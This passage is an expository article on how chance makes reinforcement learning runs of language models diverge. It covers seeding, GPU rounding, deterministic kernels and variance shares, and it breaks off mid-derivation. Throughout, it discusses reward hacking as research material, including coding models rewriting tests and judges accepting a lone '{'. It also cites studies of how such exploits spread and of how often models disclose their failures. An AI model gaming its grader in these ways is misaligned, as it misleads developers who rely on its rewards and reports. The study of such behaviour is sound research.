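# Components of randomness that make reinforcement learning runs diverge

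## Where chance enters a reinforcement learning run

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and an update to the model's weights makes the better-scoring outputs more likely. AI developers apply it to language models that have already learned from large bodies of text, mostly on tasks that a program or another model can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers or coding problems with tests. The grading is seldom perfect. A coding model can sometimes pass by rewriting the tests, and some language models used as graders accept a lone "{" as a correct answer. An exploit is a behaviour that earns reward without doing the intended task, and researchers call its spread during training reward hacking.

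How early an exploit spreads, and sometimes whether it spreads at all, depends partly on chance. A run is one training from start to finish, and its recipe is everything the experimenter chooses on purpose (starting model, prompts, reward, algorithm, settings). In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on coding problems in 325 runs under 33 recipes, and found that hacking became dominant at different steps in runs of the same recipe. Five sources of chance, each entering at a different place in the procedure, can produce such differences: the starting weights of newly added parts, the order of data and prompts, the sampling of the model's own outputs, GPU arithmetic that does not repeat exactly, and stale outputs in asynchronous training.

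### One training step

A run repeats one short cycle hundreds or thousands of times. The runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) were small. Each had 300 steps, with 32 mathematics problems per step and eight sampled answers per problem, and a second language model judged the answers. The model being trained is called the policy and can be thought of as a probability distribution over outputs. Each sampled and scored output is called a rollout, so a single run used 76,800 rollouts.

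Chance can enter before the first training step. Every run of a recipe starts from the same pretrained weights, but many recipes add new parts to them. An added head, such as a small output layer that predicts reward, starts from random weights. A LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices trained in place of the full weights, starts with one random matrix and one matrix of zeros. A recipe that trains the pretrained weights directly and adds no parts does not have this source of randomness.

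Each cycle begins when the training program draws prompts. Most programs shuffle the prompt set with a pseudorandom generator, whose whole sequence is determined by one starting number, the seed. Two runs with different shuffle seeds use the same prompts in a different order.

Next the policy generates several rollouts for each prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random from the probabilities it assigns to the possible continuations. This step involves far more random draws than any other source of randomness. The scoring rule then grades the rollouts. Grading adds more random draws if a judge model samples its verdict, but not if the scoring rule is a fixed program, which always gives the same text the same grade.

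From the rewards the algorithm computes an advantage for each rollout: how much better it scored than expected, which sets the direction and size of its push on the policy. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common choice for language models, the other rollouts from the same prompt supply the expectation. For rollout *i* in a group of *G*, with reward *r*,

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

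In a group of eight rollouts with rewards of either 1 or 0, a single rollout that earns the reward has an advantage of about +2.47, and the other seven get about −0.35 each. If six of the eight earn it, each of the six gets only about +0.54. An exploit that succeeds when every legitimate attempt fails is therefore strongly reinforced. Lyu and colleagues saw exploits take over only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times the advantage it did on easy ones.

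If all eight rewards are equal, the numerator is zero for every rollout and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Mendi and Bent (2026) report an extreme case in *Why2Speak*, where they trained a model to decide when to speak up in a conversation. About 15 in 16 groups had equal rewards for all their rollouts. With 16 prompts per iteration, a typical update therefore used only the eight rollouts of one prompt, so it depended heavily on chance. Raising the sampling temperature and using groups of 16 reduced the share of groups with equal rewards to about 3 in 16.

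The update then changes the weights, and the cycle starts again with a slightly different policy.

GPU arithmetic affects both rollout generation and the update, and unlike the other sources, it involves no random draws. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the last digits of a long sum depend on the order of addition. A GPU may add in a different order when other requests share the batch, or when parallel threads finish in a different sequence. The difference is tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the rollout then diverges. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a replication study with a small simulated agent, documents software that can produce different runs even under fixed seeds.

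Stale rollouts come from asynchronous training, a shortcut in large runs that lets some machines generate rollouts while others update the weights. In the simplest arrangement, each group waits while the other works. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained code-writing models asynchronously and sent new weights to the generating machines only once every four steps, so a rollout could come from a policy several updates old. A rollout's age when the trainer uses it depends on how long it took to write and on the timing of the machines, neither of which repeats exactly.

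### Why small differences grow

Training on a fixed dataset also involves random starting weights, a shuffled order and inexact arithmetic, but two such runs train on the same examples however far their weights drift apart. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data. Suppose two runs have the same setup, but only one happens to sample an exploit at step 10. That run's update makes the exploit slightly more likely, so it appears slightly more often in the rollouts at step 11, which feed the next update. The other run trains on attempts that don't use the exploit. After enough steps, the two runs have very little training data in common.

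Lyu and colleagues measured this acceleration. They first calculated each exploit's exposure, which is the number of rewarded samples it should yield per step if the policy never changed. Exposure equals the number of rollouts per step, times the share that contain the exploit, times the chance that the judge accepts it. Exploits that later took over had been collecting rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times this rate, because each round of reinforcement made the exploit more likely to be sampled again.

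Deng and colleagues simulated this loop. For each prompt, their simulator keeps the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack, and anything else, samples each rollout's behaviour from them, and updates them according to the results. Fitted on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the typical takeover step for unseen recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model to within 11.3%. Repeated simulations of one recipe still diverge even though the simulator contains no GPU rounding or adapter weights, so random sampling fed back through the updates is enough, in principle, to make runs diverge. This does not establish how much of the variation in real runs such sampling explains, since the fit may absorb the effects of sources that the simulator leaves out.

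*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) demonstrates this more directly by measuring how often a model discloses its own failures after training that rewards outcomes. The experimenters restored copies of a run from step 150 with the same weights, optimizer state and data order, and changed only the randomness of the rollouts from there on. The copies could still diverge in how often they disclosed a failure, so the run's eventual disclosure rate was evidently not yet determined halfway through training, or at least well after its start.

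### Discovery and amplification, whether and when

An exploit has to pass through two stages, discovery and amplification. Discovery is the first time a run samples the exploit and the reward singles it out for reinforcement. Amplification is the growth in the exploit's frequency over later updates. The usual marker for the end of this growth is the onset, which Deng and colleagues define as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. A source of chance may affect one stage and hardly affect the other, so anyone who claims that a source "causes" hacking needs to say which stage they mean.

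Whether a run discovers a rare exploit depends on chance. In a sample of 174,760 answers from Lyu and colleagues' starting model, only 19 fell into any of the 14 families of exploit they tracked, and in control runs from a policy without added exploits, no exploit took hold within 300 steps. The researchers had to add exploits through a short round of fine-tuning to study them. Even then, it took between 234 and 804 rewarded samples of an exploit before its rate rose by five percentage points, their threshold for a takeover, so luck in any single draw mattered little.

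At the other extreme, a model can already produce the exploit before the run begins. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) started GRPO from a model whose hacks already made up 56.2% of the test outputs that the grader accepted. That share rose in all five seeds, to an average of 97.8%. Chance had no visible effect on whether the exploit spread in these runs, though it could still have affected when.

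When a run ends without a takeover, it is hard to tell whether the exploit would never have taken over or just needed more time. Lyu and colleagues found that the takeover step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so an exploit with half the exposure needed about twice as long. In their main runs, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded samples per step took over. Over 300 steps, that rate produces 576 samples, which is well within the range that takeovers required. The cut-off probably reflects the length of the runs as much as any property of the exploits, and some exploits that didn't take over might have done so by step 600. A source of randomness that delays hacking past the end of a run will look, in a table of final outcomes, like one that prevents it.

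Onset timing varies considerably between runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues ran eight recipes ten times each and used five runs of each recipe to predict the median onset of the other five. The average error was 23.5%. Chance alone is likely to produce gaps of this order, and larger ones, between the onsets of individual runs.

### Sources of chance and settings

Prompt order can be a source of chance or a deliberate setting, and the two are easy to confuse. If the recipe calls for a random shuffle, the shuffle's seed is chance, because any other seed would have served the experimenter equally well. Ordering problems from easy to hard is a setting, so Deng and colleagues count it as part of the recipe. In their experiments, easy-to-hard ordering made hacking worse, and a better curriculum over the same problems let training continue 96.6% longer without hacking. These results show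 that the choice of curriculum matters, but they don't measure how much runs differ between two random shuffles.

Runs labeled by seed can also differ for reasons other than chance. Lyu and colleagues number their main runs by seed, but each seed also has its own assignment of doses, which made a given exploit 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples. Against one judge, a different exploit won under each seed, but the winner was always the one with the highest exposure, which the experimenters had raised or lowered through the doses they set.

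Sharing a seed across settings does not hold chance constant. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares four rewards using the same data, number of steps, seed and hardware. Once the rewards have made the four policies differ, the same random numbers no longer produce the same rollouts, so a difference between the results for two rewards may still be partly due to chance.

How much chance affects a run also depends on the run's settings. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a stronger checker re-examined every coding answer that a weak one had passed. When the reward followed the stronger checker's verdict, the share of hacked responses late in training ranged from 1.37% to 21.09% across three seeds. With a different formula for the corrected reward, the share was zero for the same three seeds. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the true spread under the first reward.

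Hardware is a borderline case. Experimenters choose their GPUs and batch sizes, but hardly ever for the rounding errors that come with them, so it is more useful to treat those errors as chance.

### Steady scores, unsteady behaviour

To check for luck, researchers often repeat a run with a few seeds and take the result to be stable if the average scores agree. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats high reward and similar behaviour across runs as separate aims, and recent results from language models support separating them.

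Zheng and colleagues rewarded programs for passing tests, and varied how large the test inputs could be. With only small inputs, a slow brute-force program earns full reward. They repeated training under three versions of the reward, with three seeds each. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved in one attempt had a standard deviation of about half a point or less: 61.7 ± 0.5% under the loosest of the three rewards and 61.6 ± 0.2% under the full tests. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.0 points. The share of wrong answers and crashes on hard problems under the full tests varied more, at 49.0 ± 3.3%, partly because there were only 123 hard problems. Although the pass rates were nearly equal under the loose and full rewards, programs that ran out of time or memory, which the loose reward encourages, made up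 17.3% of attempts on hard problems under the loose reward and 8.7% under the full one. That difference held across seeds, so it came from the reward rather than from chance.

Average scores sometimes vary more than this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' text, reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds, ten times the figure for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Mendi and Bent found that the sign of a behavioural effect can change between seeds. They tested how far a model's decision to speak depends on the content of its written reasoning. They measured the share of decisions that changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway, then the share that changed when they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length. The dependence gap is the second share minus the first, and a positive gap means that the retained half of the reasoning held decisions in place.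 The untrained model had a gap of +0.126. After training on accuracy alone, three seeds gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant when tested over the evaluation examples, so a researcher with only the second seed could have published a confident result with the wrong sign. Under a reward that also encouraged dependence, the gaps were +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Mendi and Bent conclude that the variation between runs exceeds the difference between the rewards, and that the proper unit of comparison is the run rather than the evaluation example. They do not report accuracy for each seed, so the study does not show whether accuracy stayed stable while the behaviour varied.

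*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* reports both the share of problems a model solved and the rate at which it disclosed its failures, across six execution configurations that differed in the details of floating-point computation. The solve rate stayed between 0.327 and 0.463, while the disclosure rate ranged from 0.186 to 0.848. Five repeats of a single configuration matched bit for bit, which rules out hidden randomness in the setup as the cause of the spread. One plausible reason disclosure varied more is that a reward for outcomes constrains the solve rate but not disclosure. Exploit rates could drift in the same way wherever cheating and honest work earn equal reward.

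## Making a run repeatable: separate seeds and deterministic GPU kernels

To find out which source of randomness made two runs diverge, an experimenter changes one source and keeps the others fixed. This works only if repeating a run with nothing changed produces exactly the same final weights. Otherwise, every comparison includes an unknown amount of noise. Careful seeding controls the random draws and adds almost no overhead. Rounding on GPUs is harder to control, and controlling it usually slows the run down.

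### Separate streams instead of one seed

Many training programs set a single global seed, and every component then draws from the same sequence of pseudorandom numbers. If one component takes an extra number, every later draw by the others shifts by one place. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Puddle World, a simple navigation task. An experimenter trains two agents with seed 0, one of which has an extra output head that predicts the next state. The head needs random starting weights, so the program draws more numbers while building that agent. It then draws the starting positions from a different point in the sequence for each agent, so the agents start in different places and receive very different rewards. The experimenter meant to test the head but has also changed the agent's experience.

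Averaging over many seeds eventually evens out the effect of luck on a comparison between two agents. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate seeds for the agent and the environment, so that both agents start in the same place when run with environment seed 0. Because the agents then share some of their luck, it takes far fewer runs to detect a real difference between them.

Language model training has the same problem. Suppose someone compares LoRA adapters of two sizes under one global seed. Initializing the larger adapter uses more random numbers, which can change the shuffle of the prompts and every token sampled afterwards. If only one of the runs learns an exploit, the experimenter cannot tell whether the adapter's size contributed.

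Each use of randomness should have its own random stream, a sequence of pseudorandom numbers with its own seed that nothing else draws from. A typical recipe needs one stream for the starting weights of added parts, one for prompt order and one for sampling rollouts. A judge model that samples its verdicts also needs one.

Rollouts need a finer division. An engine generates many of them at once, and they differ in length. If they all draw from one generator, a rollout that stops one token early shifts the numbers that the others receive. The way around this is to compute a new seed for every rollout:

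seed = H(rollout seed, step, prompt, sample number)

H is a hash function, which turns its inputs into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. Sample 3 for prompt 1,187 at step 40 therefore gets the same random numbers regardless of which machine generates it or what the other rollouts do. Each prompt needs a permanent identifier, because using its position in the batch would make sampling depend on the shuffle again. H must also return the same number for the same inputs in every process, which Python's built-in hash function does not do for text by default.

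Prompt order still affects the sampling seeds. If a new shuffle moves a prompt from step 40 to step 90, its seed changes. Using the prompt's visit count instead of the step number would keep the seed the same, but the rollouts would still differ because the policy changes between those steps.

A fixed seed can also fail to reproduce a rollout because of the inference engine, the software that generates the text. Two widely used open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, have a deterministic mode. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested seeded sampling in SGLang's deterministic mode. A rollout stayed the same when every other request in its batch also sampled with temperature. It changed in all 20 test cases where another request always took the most likely token or sampled only from the most likely ones. An evaluation job that uses either of those settings on the same server could therefore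 change the training run's rollouts.

A run's inputs can change without anyone noticing. The chat template of Llama 3.2 inserts the date into the prompt, so the prompt changes if an experiment runs past midnight. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that this could produce an apparent divergence of up to 37.6% between GPU types where there would otherwise have been none. They fixed the date to prevent this. Saving a run's exact input tokens would also catch the problem.

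### Checking that a run repeats

Running the recipe twice with every seed unchanged and comparing the weights shows whether the run is repeatable. Comparing scores is not enough, since quite different models can score the same. A hash of the weights is short and changes if any bit does, so the training program can record one every ten steps or so. The hash should also cover the optimizer's state, because a difference there will affect the weights later.

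If the fingerprints match at step 40 and differ at step 50, the experimenter reruns that stretch and compares every step. In the first step that differs, the experimenter then compares the intermediate results in the order the program produces them. If the prompts match but the rollouts differ, that points to the sampling or the inference engine's arithmetic. If the rollouts match but the rewards differ, that points to the grader, perhaps because a slow program finishes within the time limit only when the machine is idle. If the rewards match but the gradients differ, the cause is in the update.

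Two matching runs on a lightly loaded machine are weak evidence of repeatability, because the conditions that change the arithmetic may not have varied. Xin and colleagues test more strictly by running a request in a reference batch, running it again in the same batch or a changed one, and comparing its first 16 log-probabilities bit by bit. This comparison can reveal a numerical change even when the tokens stay the same. Their 26 tests change the other requests, the request's position in the batch, or how much of its prompt the engine has already processed and stored. With its standard settings, SGLang failed nine of the tests on Llama-3.1-70B and five on the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B.

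### Why the same sum comes out differently

When a computer rounds after each addition, the order of the numbers can change the total. If every result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 at each step. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs round in binary and usually keep more digits than this while they add, but order can still change their totals. In a more extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), eight numbers whose true sum is zero produced 102 different totals over 10,000 random orderings.

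Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that in text generation the order varies because the number of requests the GPU processes together varies. People often blame a race between the GPU's parallel threads instead, but a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gets the same bits every time.

A server groups incoming requests into batches, which are larger when the server is busier. In a large batch, each GPU core can compute a whole sum. A small batch has too few sums to keep every core busy, so the kernel (the GPU program for one operation) may split each sum across several cores and then add the partial results. Splitting a sum changes how the additions are grouped, and therefore how they round.

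An engine that always gives the same outputs for the same set of requests is deterministic, but it can still give a different output for one request when the other requests in the batch change. Batch-invariant kernels prevent this by computing bit-identical results for a request regardless of what else is in its batch.

Batch invariance matters more for experiments that change part of a run than for repeating a run unchanged. On dedicated machines, a run without asynchronous training may form the same batches in the same order each time, and so repeat exactly even without batch-invariant kernels. But if the experimenter changes the random stream of one prompt, its rollouts end at different lengths and the batch shrinks at different moments, which changes the rounding in rollouts that the experimenter meant to leave alone.

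Recording the batches is an alternative that can reproduce past arithmetic, but it does not solve this problem because the record cannot supply the right batches for rollouts that have changed. *ScaleRLT* (2026) studied models that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly, and recomputed the log-probabilities of rollouts by replaying their original batches. All 167 test cases matched bit for bit, including 36 in which the batch had shrunk as rollouts finished. Matching failed whenever the replay used a different kernel implementation, and also when a rollout from a shared batch ran alone.

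Races between threads matter in the update. Some kernels use atomic additions, which let many cores add to the same number in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab notes that generating text typically uses no atomic additions, but that the backward pass of attention, which computes gradients, often does. A run can therefore drift because its updates vary, even if its rollouts are perfectly repeatable.

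The number of GPUs also changes the order of addition. Large models often use tensor parallelism, which spreads each layer's weights over several GPUs. In some layers, each GPU computes part of every sum, and the GPUs then combine their parts. Eight GPUs split a sum into more parts than four do, so the rounding differs even if each kernel is batch-invariant. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of GPU count and batch size on competition mathematics problems, with fixed random seeds. With ordinary kernels, an 8-billion-parameter model gave 12 different answers to every problem. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.87.

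Different types of GPU also add numbers in different orders. Cooper and colleagues compared three Nvidia GPUs (A100, L40S and H100) on seven matrix multiplications. With Nvidia's own library, none of the seven gave the same bits on all three. The library chooses among its kernels by undocumented rules that depend on the GPU type and the size of the matrices. Autotuning, in which software times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, can cause the same problem. In a separate test, one autotuner chose the same version on all three GPU types for only three of nine matrix sizes. When the researchers repeated the search on a single GPU, its choice changed for one size in nine, because some versions were almost equally fast and their order changed between timings. Software that tunes itself at startup can therefore introduce randomness before a run draws any random numbers.

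Even a software update can break repeatability. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a GPU's driver sometimes produces the final machine code when a program loads, so a new driver can change the result of an unchanged program. PyTorch, the most common training framework, has a deterministic mode that substitutes repeatable operations and raises an error where it has none, but it guarantees repeatable results only within a single release on a single platform. Anyone who wants to repeat a run months later should therefore save the whole software environment along with the seeds, and use the same type and number of GPUs.

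### What deterministic kernels achieve and cost

Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token so that random sampling played no part. The 1,000 completions, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct texts, and the most common one occurred only 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

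The main change was to fix how each kernel divides its sums. In attention, where a sum runs over all the earlier tokens, a kernel might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 in one batch and into a different number of pieces in the next. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of a piece, for example at 256, which gives three full pieces and one of 232 regardless of the batch. The change made generation slower. On a model with 8 billion parameters, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with standard kernels and 42 seconds with the better of two deterministic versions, though the company had not tried hard to optimize either version.

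SGLang's developers then built these kernels into their engine and cut the overhead to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). They also worked with the developers of slime, a reinforcement learning framework, to make entire training runs repeatable. The overhead was higher when Xin and colleagues served two larger models on four GPUs each. Depending on the load, generating text took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token in SGLang's deterministic mode as with its standard settings.

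Zhang and colleagues extended the guarantee to different numbers of GPUs. Their tree-based invariant kernels add numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on along a fixed binary tree. Each GPU computes one branch, and the GPUs combine their results along the rest of the tree, so the order of additions doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. For each problem, all 12 combinations of GPU count and batch size gave the same answer. Latency was 22% to 63% higher than with ordinary kernels, and the higher figures partly reflect unoptimized code.

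Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels meant to give the same results on different types of GPU. The kernels avoid the GPU's specialized matrix units, whose internal rounding Nvidia does not document, and fix the order of additions from the matrix sizes alone. All seven test multiplications gave identical bits on the three types of GPU tested. The kernels ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier method that aimed at agreement across GPUs by computing in higher precision. They cover only a model's linear layers, so attention could still differ between GPUs.

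Xin and colleagues reduced the slowdown for a fixed set of machines. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the engine switches between kernels according to the batch. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that this choice depends on, fixes them, and then spends 10 to 20 minutes searching for the fastest settings for the expected workload. With Detent, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long to generate as with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. The highest of those figures come from overloaded servers with growing queues, so the comparison on rollouts is more useful here. On three models, Detent generated seeded rollouts at 84% to 92% of the standard speed and 1.15 to 1.35 times as fast as SGLang's deterministic mode. All 512 test rollouts per model repeated bit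 for bit when the surrounding batch changed.

LLM-42 instead generates text with ordinary fast kernels, checks it against the result of computing in a fixed order, and redoes any part that differs. This suits a service where few requests need to be exactly repeatable. In a repeatable training run, every rollout must be, and Xin and colleagues found that LLM-42 then took about four to five times as long as Detent.

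DeepSeek, which develops very large models, reports having made its whole training process deterministic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant and deterministic kernels that give bitwise identical results in pre-training, later training and text generation. Yang and colleagues explain that DeepSeek replaced Nvidia's matrix library with its own and removed race conditions from the backward pass by giving each group of cores its own buffer and adding the buffers in a fixed order. By DeepSeek's own account, the overhead is minimal.

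Detent's guarantee holds only for one model on one fixed set of machines and settings, and some 8-bit number formats break it because they use a scaling factor computed from the whole batch. New kernels can also make results depend on the batch again. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined 83 published kernels written by AI agents and confirmed that 19 were not batch-invariant. Deterministic kernels also don't prevent timing races in asynchronous training.

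### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Most reinforcement learning programs for language models run the policy in both an inference engine, which generates the rollouts, and a separate training engine, which then computes the probabilities of the same tokens to update the weights. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the result as one checkpoint that behaves like several slightly different models. Part of the difference is inherent in the task, because the inference engine produces a rollout token by token while the trainer processes it all at once, so the two engines group their sums differently.

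*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the disagreement on a token *a* in context *s* as

δ = log π_train(a | s) − log π_rollout(a | s)

where π is the probability that each engine assigns to the token under the same weights. The average size of δ in a batch was small, but for a few tokens it came close to 1, which means that one engine considered the token about 2.7 times as likely as the other did.

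The experiments suggest that such errors do not cancel over thousands of rollouts, as pure noise would tend to. The researchers built VeXact, an inference engine that matches the trainer bit for bit, and compared it with vLLM under a simple algorithm that uses each batch of rollouts for one update. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until about step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753.

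The bias appeared in GRPO, which scales each token's update by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the engine sampled it. The trainer can recompute the older probability or take it from the inference engine, in this case vLLM. When the trainer recomputed it, the distortion depended on the sign of the advantage and was larger for tokens from below-average rollouts. The training reward of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps and eventually to almost zero. Taking the probability from vLLM prevented the final collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4, compared with 0.93 using VeXact. In the first ten steps of a separate test with mismatched engines, 17.3% of tokens became less likely despite a positive advantage or more likely despite a negative one.

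Other groups have found the same pattern. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems three times. Without correction, the reward collapsed partway through and the loss spiked around step 318. Importance weighting, which rescales updates to allow for the difference between the engines, prevented the collapse, as did making the engines agree exactly. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics and reached 73% accuracy with exact agreement, 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with ordinary kernels. Xin and colleagues saw the reward fall from 0.733 to 0.436 between steps 299 and 500 under standard settings, while the reward in their exact version rose to 0.843 by step 600.

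Much of this evidence compares one training curve with another, and a run may collapse by chance. Four groups' results agree, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But Xin and colleagues chose a recipe that earlier researchers had seen collapse, and the VeXact experiments on the smaller model used the same training problems, so the damage may be milder in an ordinary recipe. The experiments measured reward and accuracy, and they don't show whether a mismatch makes an exploit more or less likely to spread.

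The disagreement is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. A router scores the experts and picks those with the highest scores. If two experts have almost the same score, a rounding error can change which one is picked, turning a tiny numerical difference into a large one. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, passed about 20 million generated tokens through a second engine and found that about 10% of router decisions differed, and that 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer.

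The fix records which experts the inference engine chose and makes the trainer use the same ones, which slows training by 3.45%. The average divergence between the inference engine and the trainer fell from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a comparable model without experts. This makes training more stable but not repeatable, because the inference engine's choices still vary with the batch and the trainer copies them.

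The systematic part of the mismatch pushes every run with the same pair of engines in a similar direction, so for someone tracing an exploit to its cause, it is closer to a setting than to a source of chance. Replacing ordinary kernels with exactly matching ones removes both this bias and the noise, so if 6 of 10 ordinary runs learned an exploit and only 2 of 10 exact runs did, the experimenter could not attribute the difference to noise. A third group of runs would help, using engines that each repeat exactly but disagree with one another. Xin and colleagues had such a pair when they combined SGLang's deterministic mode with a separate trainer that used batch-invariant operations. The two gave identical probabilities for only 9.9% to 63.9% of tokens, depending on the step.

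### How quickly rounding becomes a new draw

A token sampled with a fixed random number changes only if rounding moves the boundary between two tokens past that number. Suppose this happens to one token in 10,000, and that rollouts are 1,000 tokens long. The chance that a rollout contains at least one changed token is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. In a step with 256 rollouts, as in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, about 24 would change. From its first changed token on, each of these is in effect a new sample. The update then differs too, so from the second step on the two runs no longer share a policy.

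The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, but whether two runs separate hardly depends on it. Even at one token in 10 million, a step of 256,000 tokens has a 2.5% chance of containing a change, so the first change would come after about 40 steps on average. Fewer than one in 2,000 runs of 300 steps would have no change. A lower rate makes two runs separate later, which can matter if the exploit takes hold early.

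Measurements on real servers suggest that load often changes a model's output. Xin and colleagues gave SGLang the same 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load, always taking the most likely token. With standard settings, the text of the solution changed for 790 problems on one model and 484 on another. The final answer changed for only 33 and 16, and the first model's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Rounding changed many of the texts but barely changed the average score, much as a new set of random samples would.

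This makes it easy to misread an experiment. Suppose someone repeats a run with the same rollout seed, and only one of the two runs learns to cheat. The sampling of rollouts may still have made the difference, because rounding gave the second run different rollouts, and one of those may have been the first to contain the exploit. Changing the rollout seed doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because the new runs differ in their rounding too. Both experiments could show the same spread of outcomes, since either a new seed or a difference in rounding is enough to make runs diverge. Studies of Atari-playing agents have likewise found that GPU noise alone can do this.

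With deterministic kernels, the experimenter can hold the rounding fixed while changing the rollout stream, or keep the stream and change the rounding by switching to a deterministic kernel that adds in a different order. Switching kernels would still affect the exploit mostly by changing the rollouts, so "GPU noise caused the hack" and "a lucky rollout caused the hack" can both be true of the same run.

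## Two meanings of "this source matters"

Once runs are exactly reproducible and each source of randomness has its own random stream, an experimenter can test a source in two ways. One is to change only that source and see how much the outcomes vary. The other is to keep that source the same in two runs, vary everything else, and see whether the outcomes are similar. People summarize the results of either test as "initialization matters" or "prompt order doesn't matter", but the tests measure different quantities, and a source can score zero on one and the maximum on the other.

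### Two shares of the variance

Let Y be the outcome of a run, such as the share of final rollouts that use an exploit, or 1 if the exploit took over and 0 if it did not. Let X be the source under test, for example the prompt shuffle, and let Z be all the other sources combined, including GPU rounding. X and Z together determine the outcome, so Y = f(X, Z), where f is the whole training procedure. X and Z must be independent. Using separate random number streams ensures this for the random draws.

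E[·] is an average over runs, and Var(·) is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. E[Y | X] is the average outcome for one particular shuffle over all values of the other sources. Var(Y | Z) is the variance that remains when the other sources stay at one particular setting and only the shuffle changes. The two shares are then

first-order share: S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

total share: T = E[Var(Y | Z)] / Var(Y)

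For the first-order share, the experimenter compares the average results of different shuffles. For the total share, the experimenter measures the spread across shuffles while holding the other sources fixed, repeats this at many settings of those sources, and averages the spreads.

Both quantities come from global sensitivity analysis, a field that traces the uncertainty in a simulation's output to its inputs. Sáo, Roustant and Maciel (2024), in *Fast pick-freeze estimation of Sobol' sensitivity maps using basis expansions*, connect them through the law of total variance:

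Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Z]) + E[Var(Y | Z)]

Dividing by Var(Y) shows that T equals 1 minus the share that the other sources explain without X. Fixing X removes a fraction S of the variance on average, while fixing everything except X leaves a fraction T. T is never smaller than S, and any gap between them comes from interactions, meaning effects of X that depend on the values of the other sources. If there are no interactions, S equals T for every source and the shares add up to 1. Interactions make the first-order shares add up to less than 1 and the total shares to more than 1, because an interaction counts toward the total share of every source involved.

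For a yes-or-no outcome, even an important source can have a small first-order share. Suppose an exploit takes over in 60% of runs under half of the possible starting weights and in 20% under the other half. It takes over in 40% of runs overall, so Var(Y) = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Each group's average is 0.2 from the overall mean, so Var(E[Y | X]) = 0.2² = 0.04 and S = 0.04 / 0.24 ≈ 0.17. The starting weights explain only about a sixth of the variance, even though hacking is three times as likely under one half of them as under the other.

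### Why the correlation between paired runs equals the first-order share

Take two runs with the same X and independent values Z and Z′ of everything else, so that Y = f(X, Z) and Y′ = f(X, Z′). Write g(X) for E[Y | X]. For any given X, the two outcomes depend on separate draws, so they are independent and each has the average g(X). The average of their product is then g(X)², and averaging over X gives

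E[YY′] = E[g(X)²]

Both runs have the same overall mean, E[g(X)]. Their covariance is therefore

Cov(Y, Y′) = E[YY′] − E[Y]E[Y′] = E[g(X)²] − (E[g(X)])² = Var(g(X)) = Var(E[Y | X])

A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Y and Y′ have the same distribution, so that product is Var(Y), and

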